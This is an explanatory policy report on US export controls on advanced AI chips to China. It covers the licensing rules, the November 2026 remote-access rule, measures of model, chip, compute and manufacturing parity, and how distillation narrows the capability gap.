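# Can Export Controls on AI Computing Power Have a Lasting Exit Once the Restricted Country Catches Up?

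## What compute controls are and what an exit from them means

Compute controls are export rules that limit a country's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, whether bought or rented, or to the tools used to make them. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI, which depends on how many chips a developer has and how capable each one is. The United States has applied such controls since October 2022, mainly to China, to keep a lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The controls become less useful as China catches up in models and chipmaking, but no government has said what would end them or what should follow.

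### Why chips, and who makes them

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Training, the stage in which a model learns from its data, uses the most compute. A model's general performance improves predictably with more compute, in patterns researchers call scaling laws. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the hardware behind an advanced model consists of tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in large data centres with their own networking, cooling and power. US officials were following the scaling laws closely before October 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). If the laws held, a country short of advanced chips would struggle to build and run the best models.

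Compute is also the easiest of these inputs to withhold, because chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to ship, while algorithms and datasets are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters of chips are hard to hide and that officials can count chips and rate their performance.

Very few firms supply advanced AI chips and the tools needed to make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and the American firm Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and cost over $100 million each. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also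 lists the American companies that dominate chip-design software and several kinds of factory tool. It adds the three producers of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips, which are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Washington could therefore cut off most of the supply by acting alone or by persuading a few partners. It had already done so once, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked a sale that would have given China its first EUV machine in 2019. Sastry and colleagues caution that this concentration could change over time.

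### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Sellers must get a licence before shipping a controlled item to a restricted destination, so the controls are not a flat ban. BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant the licence.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its "total processing performance", or TPP. BIS takes the manufacturer's stated peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, doubles it, and multiplies the result by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, one of the chips that the first rule caught, has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reproduces the threshold, which is a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600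 for chips that also meet a condition on performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area). The density condition catches small chips that buyers could combine in large numbers.

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence even for an item made abroad, if it was made with US technology, software or equipment. This allows BIS to stop a Taiwanese factory from filling a Chinese order.

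A separate policy sets how officials treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal but may still approve individual cases, as BIS made clear in October 2023. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without that presumption. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the system, lets BIS change such policies without advance notice or public comment, so it can do this immediately.

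### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment. It used a chip's processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips as criteria. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading products with links just slow enough to fall outside the rule. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping link speed as a criterion and adding performance density. BIS also extended licence requirements to some 43 more countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chip designers who worked around a cut-off that "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia still brought out another compliant chip, the H20. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to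 the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS restricted the H20 in the spring of 2025 and licensed it for sale that summer.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, would have gone much further. It sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen partners faced no licence requirement, most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption that licences would be denied. The rule also controlled the most advanced closed models' weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would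 not enforce the rule.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All these rules applied to the physical chip. A Chinese developer could still rent processors in a Malaysian data centre and use them over a network, without any chip entering China. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Southeast Asian countries became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. According to BIS (2026), the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the existing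 restrictions.

A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. The companies in question have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converted the threshold into hardware:

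| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

These numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of chips used for a frontier model. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much. An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share workloads through a network.

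Sellers must collect evidence of how the data centre screens its own customers, including who owns them. If the centre refuses or cannot supply this evidence, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use. An operator that later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold also needs a licence for that change of use. Centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Officials will review applications case by case. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the parties report the arrangement to BIS.

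A second part of the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a heightened risk that buyers there will divert them. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

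The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which had remained in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months. This removes the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) nonetheless describes the long-term direction since October 2022 as expansion, "albeit in fits and starts".

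It is uncertain how well the new control will hold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has the statutory power to regulate computing services in this way, because BIS had backed a bill to grant that power and Congress has not enacted it. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, but Morrison Foerster calls that reading contestable. The control does not cover data centres inside the United States, where no export takes place.

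### What officials say the controls are for

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the best-known statement of the controls' aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

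The older aim implies a rule for relaxing controls. If a two-generation lead is enough, each new American generation frees an older one for export, so the ceiling on sales rises as the technology advances. Officials can check at any time whether the lead is wide enough. The newer aim doesn't specify how large a lead is enough. Whether the lead is three years or three months, a longer one would serve the aim better, so the aim is never fully met. Even at parity, officials pursuing it would have reason to keep any control that could still win the United States a few weeks.

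The word "possible" may imply a limit, since a control that adds nothing to the lead no longer serves the aim. To tell when a control has reached that point, officials would need to know how far China would have come without it, which nobody can observe directly. Any reason to end a control sooner has to come from outside the aim, such as the sales that American chipmakers lose.

Other official statements imply different end points for the controls. The Congressional Research Service summarises the aims as sustaining the American lead, slowing China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence, and hindering its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry. In the January 2026 rule, BIS aimed to maintain "technological superiority" and ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed America's, a standard that any American lead, however small,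 would meet. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) also identifies a commercial purpose for the H200 sales, which was to keep Chinese firms on US-designed chips. That purpose requires selling more chips, and it no longer applies once those firms stop wanting them.

### Exit conditions and durable exits

An exit condition is a stated event or measurement that would lead a government to relax or end a control. It could be a date, a certain ratio between the two countries' total compute, or a finding that buyers can get comparable goods elsewhere. Governments can also relax controls without an exit condition. In July 2025, BIS withdrew a licence requirement on chip-design software as part of a trade bargain, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. A later bargain could bring the requirement back.

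The existing regulations contain part of an exit condition. Under one of the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, officials review a licence application case by case if a foreign-made item that is not subject to the licence requirements performs the same function. This makes the treatment of individual applications more lenient but leaves the control in place.

A relaxation is a durable exit if the government does not soon reverse it and the security aim is either met by other means or no longer needs meeting. The decision to shelve the Diffusion Rule shows how a relaxation can soon be reversed. Reuters reported in May 2026 that the decision had opened a gap. According to the former State Department official Chris McGuire, the gap let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS issued guidance to close it, and the remote-access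 rule, with its lower threshold, followed in November. The reversal did not restore the earlier position, because the guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had already bought.

A relaxation can pass the first test but fail the second if a government lifts its controls and never reimposes them, but its rival then builds the military systems that the controls were meant to prevent. The second test also assumes that the government's aim can be met without keeping the largest possible lead forever. If the aim is "as large of a lead as possible", every relaxation that reduces the lead is a failure, so a government that wants a durable exit must first adopt a narrower aim, such as keeping a fixed lead or denying its rival particular military uses. It could then keep the controls with no end date, remove them early, relax them in steps, export chips with built-in restrictions, or replace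 the controls with an agreement between the rivals.

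## Different kinds of parity and where each stands

Each of these options depends on how close China is to catching up, and it can catch up in four ways that need not happen together. Capability parity means China's best models perform about as well as the best American ones. Chip parity means China can make chips of comparable quality and volume without importing any. Compute parity means the two countries have equal total AI compute, whoever made the chips. Manufacturing parity means China can also build the tools its chip factories need.

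Chinese developers could match American models with less compute, by using it more efficiently or by learning from American models' outputs. China could reach compute parity by importing chips, even if its own factories made no progress. Those factories could reach chip parity using Dutch lithography machines but would still depend on foreign toolmakers. In late 2026 China is closest to parity in models and furthest from it in tools, so controls on tools are likely to stay effective longest.

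### Measuring a gap between models

Analysts usually measure capability parity by the capability gap in months, meaning how long ago the leader's models first reached the follower's current level. This requires a single scale for all models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but each benchmark suits the models of its own time, so Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years.

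The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from educational testing called Item Response Theory. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method, and CAISI (2026) gives the formula. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model solves a task half of the time when θ equals δ. Analysts choose the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then find when an American model first passed a given Chinese model's score.

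In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated how far Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, trailed the US frontier. Its preliminary ECI score was about 155.5, between those of two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, so the gap was within that range. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models, which evens out the jumps between releases, gave a gap of 6.1 months.

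These gaps are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The backward-looking gap is the difference in points divided by the leader's recent rate of improvement, while the forward-looking gap is the same difference divided by the follower's future rate. If the difference is 8 points, a leader that has been gaining 2 points a month passed the follower's level four months ago, but a follower gaining 1 point a month will need eight months to reach the leader's present level.

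The forward-looking gap is a forecast, so it is less certain. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, which has an estimated score of 161, in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it eleven months later, in March 2027. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and its rival Z.ai gave gaps of just under nine months. These projected gaps are all well above the backward-looking figure for Kimi K3 because the best American models have been improving faster on this scale.

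Both kinds of gap are normally measured between public release dates, which can understate the American lead. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Fable 5, an Anthropic model with about the same score, came out in June. If the February version was already as capable as Fable 5, a gap measured from Fable 5's release leaves out about three and a half months. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the lead is understated only to the extent that American developers wait longer to release theirs. scaling01 thinks they do, partly because they test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month.

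### The model gap in 2026

By Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a reasonable proxy for comparing the two countries. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points.

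Mozilla, which promotes open models, put the difference on 1 September at five points in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier.

CAISI found a longer gap when it tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in April 2026. It placed the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The two sets of results differ mainly in the choice of tests:

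| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 96–97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results. From the combined results, it estimated that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times V4 Pro's.

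Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a similar pattern across Chinese models, which were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Tveit Ihle suggests that Chinese developers optimize their models for the public tests, possibly without meaning to. If so, public benchmarks understate how far behind the models are.

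CAISI's estimate also has weaknesses. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that its chart shows the gap widening while an independent index showed it roughly steady. The estimate also describes the gap as of spring 2026, before stronger Chinese models came out in June and July.

The gap also varies by subject. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which was released in August.

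Kimi K3 was close to the frontier on general rankings, but a joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models succeeded 20 times on average. A government that wanted only to deny China particular military uses would have more reason to track results like these than a general index.

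### Why percentage gaps look smaller

By other measures, China was almost level with the United States in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at around 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, called this the smallest gap on record. Stanford's 2026 AI Index had reported a gap of 2.7 percent in March.

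The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying scores as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. Arena scores have no natural zero, so the percentage gap between them means little. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 percent although no model had changed. The 39-point difference is meaningful because, by the usual formula for such ratings, it implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That lead is small, but it measures which answers people like, and both models may handle most of the voters' questions well.

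A test also cannot show a large gap once both models score above 95 percent, as they did in the mathematics contests that CAISI used. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. An average weighted towards basic tasks will therefore make the gap look small.

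Percentage gaps also depend on whose model came out last. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September, after several American releases, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The ranking is based on the "Intelligence Index", which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). That is a gap of 28 percent, less than two months after the reported record low.

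Part of that change may be due to a change in the index's tests. GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, but the firm then switched to a different set of tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Scores from before and after the switch are not comparable. An exit condition written as a percentage could therefore take effect or stop applying because a private company changed its tests.

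A gap in months avoids this problem, because analysts can rescore older models on the new tests and look up the dates again. It also accounts for how fast the leader is improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro can be 18 points behind and still only three months behind if American models improved quickly during the autumn. But the gap in months also depends on the choice of tests. scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, about a third of the gap on the ECI. The trend lines showed China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index, but they never crossed on the ECI.

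### Chips: quality and volume

Chip quality is easier to measure than model quality because manufacturers publish specifications. In April 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) described Huawei's Ascend 910C as China's best chip and compared it with Nvidia's H200, which has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory). The comparison implies that the 910C has a total processing performance (TPP), the measure US regulators use, of about 12,000. That is a third of the TPP of Nvidia's newer B200 and less than a quarter of the B300's. Huawei's own forecasts show its chips improving more slowly than Nvidia's.

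Huawei's newer chip is the Ascend 950PR. In April, Chan told a congressional committee that he expected Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's latest two generations in processing performance, memory capacity and bandwidth (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more power for the same work. China can supply some of that extra power, since it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that extra power is useless without chips to run on it.

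Volume is much harder to establish. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite the disagreement as a sign of how little outsiders know about Chinese production. If all of these chips were 910Cs, they would have the processing power of 150,000 to 600,000 H200s. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, so even production at the higher estimate would meet less than a third of that demand.

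For 2026, Chan cites expected production of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs and a plan by Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, to deliver 500,000 AI chips. Market shares are firmer evidence of Chinese chips in use than these plans and forecasts. Domestic makers supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, about half of it from Huawei, whereas Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more before 2023. Z.ai has fitted out a data centre with at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips to develop and run its models, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. But a high share of a market short of imports is still far from chip parity, which also requires matching American volumes.

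Memory may limit China's output of AI chips as much as processors do. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which the US export controls also cover. Qian says the volume of advanced chips and memory is the binding limit on China's computing power, and that China is far behind in both. If memory is the scarcer of the two, forecasts based on how many processors Huawei can make will be too high.

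### Total compute

Analysts measure compute parity by the compute ratio, which is the leader's total AI compute divided by the restricted country's, so parity would be 1 to 1. They estimate each country's stock of AI chips and weight each chip by its performance. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio at roughly 10 to 1 in April 2026, and think it probably lies between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a higher ratio of about 16 to 1 for the compute that leading developers use for training. The national ratio also includes chips that serve customers or belong to companies far from the frontier. If both figures are right, the share of national compute that leading developers use for training is about 1.6 times as large in the United States as in China.

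That inference is rough because Chinese developers also use chips in other countries, which a national count can miss. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in places such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

Spending gives a rough indication of where the compute ratio is heading. Goldman Sachs projected that five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for four large Chinese ones, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. Spending on each side is growing by roughly 80 percent a year. If that continues, the compute ratio will probably change slowly unless chip sales to China rise. However, a dollar may buy less compute in China because the best chips are hard to get there.

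The largest uncertainty is the size of China's chip stock. Analysts must add up domestic production, legal imports and smuggled chips, then estimate how long chips last. If China has 25 percent more compute than they think, an estimated ratio of 10 to 1 is really 8 to 1. Errors also persist because chips stay in use for years. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it had imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan.

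Compute would still matter if the two countries had equal models, because it limits how many copies of a model each can run. Kimi K3 is so large that one standard configuration calls for 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. With a 10-to-1 advantage in compute, the United States could run about ten times as many copies of an equally demanding model and use AI for far more work in research, business or defence.

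### Chipmaking tools

Manufacturing parity is the hardest of the four to quantify. A practical test is whether Chinese factories could make leading-edge chips in volume using only Chinese tools. They cannot yet, and lithography is a major obstacle.

Chinese factories cannot buy EUV machines, so they use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose longer wavelength of light prints coarser patterns. To make finer patterns, they print a single layer of the chip in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error, so fewer of the chips on each silicon wafer work. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and other Chinese factories still aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years, according to press reports that Chan cites.

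China is still working to replace the DUV machines as well. As of April 2026, SMIC was testing the country's first home-made immersion DUV machine, a type that sharpens the image by placing water between the lens and the wafer. It comes from Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thought commercial use was probably years away. A prototype does not prove that its builders can make a production machine, which has to print wafers day after day with very few defects.

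| Kind of parity | Measure | Latest value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Backward-looking gap in months | About 3 months (Raschka, December 2026); about 8 months (CAISI, April 2026) | Choice of tests; unreleased models |
| Chip | Performance per chip and yearly output | Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's processing power and a third of the B200's; Huawei may make 750,000 newer chips in 2026 | Actual output (estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to 800,000); memory supply |
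| Compute | Compute ratio | About 10 to 1 nationally; about 16 to 1 in leading developers' training compute | Size of the Chinese stock, including smuggled chips and chips abroad |
| Manufacturing | Ability to make leading-edge chips in volume with domestic tools alone | Not reached; a DUV machine in testing and an EUV prototype (April 2026) | Time from prototype to reliable production |

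## How a compute advantage becomes a capability lead and how it erodes

The United States has roughly ten to sixteen times as much AI compute as China, but the best American models are only a few months ahead. Chips produce part of that lead, and Chinese developers have several ways to make up for the chips they lack. If their models catch up, the value of the remaining controls will depend largely on which of these methods they used.

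### From more chips to better models

With more chips, a developer can run more experiments. Testing whether a new method still works as models get larger takes a lot of compute. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that can learn from what others have already done, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

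More chips also allow larger training runs. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used before, so the ratio between two developers' compute matters more than the absolute difference. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In RL, developers set a model a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, and let it experiment to find a solution.

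After training a model, a developer needs chips to run it. A developer with more chips can serve more customers and use the revenue to help buy more chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Developers can also use copies of their best models for AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but expected it to become much larger within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed constant, because the developer with more and better copies would improve its methods faster.

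The best models do not always come from the training runs that use the most compute. Epoch AI, for example, thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size.

### Converting a compute ratio into months

As the newsletter ChinaTalk describes it, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated the American lead from the 16-to-1 ratio of leading American developers' compute to that of their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past, IFP concluded that this advantage alone should put American models about 13 months ahead. It then estimated that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to Epoch AI's measured average of seven, which gives the estimate some support, although two errors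 could also cancel out.

These figures allow a rough conversion for other ratios. Suppose every doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead. A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A ratio of 10 to 1 then gives a lead of 10.8 months, and 4 to 1, or two doublings, gives 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation in IFP's estimate to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which also fits the formula. The formula is still only an illustration built on one estimate.

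The gap that remains after copying depends on how much copying recovers as the compute ratio falls. It might always recover 6.5 months ("fixed recovery"), or it might always recover half of the lead ("proportional recovery"):

| Compute ratio | Lead from compute alone (months) | Gap with fixed recovery (months) | Gap with proportional recovery (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
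| 10 to 1 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 8 to 1 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2 to 1 | 3.3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With fixed recovery, Chinese models reach parity while the United States still has four times as much compute, but with proportional recovery they reach it only when compute is equal. An exit condition based on model parity could therefore end the controls while they still protect a large compute advantage, or only after that advantage is gone.

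### How far to trust the conversion

The figure of 3.25 months depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The formula holds if the leader's effective compute, meaning its compute adjusted for better methods, grows at a steady percentage rate and both sides get the better methods at the same time. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is then where the leader was when its effective compute was a sixteenth of today's. If that was 13 months ago, effective compute at the frontier has been doubling every 3.25 months, or growing about thirteenfold a year. If it doubled every 6.5 months instead, the same 16-to-1 ratio would give the leader a 26-month lead. If it doubled twice as fast as now, the lead would be only 6.5 months, although the difference in capability would be just as large.

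Some evidence supports fixed recovery. If distillation cuts the compute needed for a given result by a constant factor, it saves a constant number of doublings and so a constant number of months. Epoch AI thinks distillation cuts compute several-fold, which is consistent with the factor of four in IFP's estimate. But the same factor may not apply at every ratio, and the evidence comes from only a few models.

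Fixed recovery also can't continue all the way to parity, because copying takes time. Chinese developers must wait until an American model is available, collect its outputs and train on them. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a training run might take. Suppose copying can never bring a follower closer than that. With fixed recovery, the model gap would fall to three months at a compute ratio of about 7.6 to 1. It would stay there until the ratio fell to about 1.9 to 1, when China's own compute would start to narrow it further. Between those ratios, China could quadruple its compute relative to America's without changing the model gap. A steady three-month gap therefore would not show that the controls were preserving the compute advantage.

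ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has expressed a similar view of copying. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported reason was to avoid angering the White House. Another, reported by a Chinese news outlet, was that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead.

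Recovery also depends on how soon American developers release their models. ChinaTalk argues that if they held each one back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The delay might therefore do little to change the gap between the two countries' best models.

### What copying contributes

Distillation is useful to a follower mainly because it saves trial and error. American developers pay for long reinforcement learning runs to find out how a model can solve hard problems. A Chinese developer can collect that model's solutions and train its own model to imitate them. It can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often (CNAS, 2026). Developers everywhere use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models.

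DeepSeek's experiments show how much a small model can gain. After training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, one small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model that reasons through problems before answering, with versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Active parameters are the parts of a model that take part in producing each piece of text:

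| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Contest mathematics (AIME) | General mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score in general mathematics but less than half of it in science and contest mathematics. How much compute distillation saves therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that it saved several times the initial training compute on the science questions but more than a hundred times as much on general mathematics.

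Wider sets of tests suggest a smaller saving. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Developers who distill other models still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, and distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse in general use.

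Collecting enough data does not seem to be the main obstacle. A developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times.

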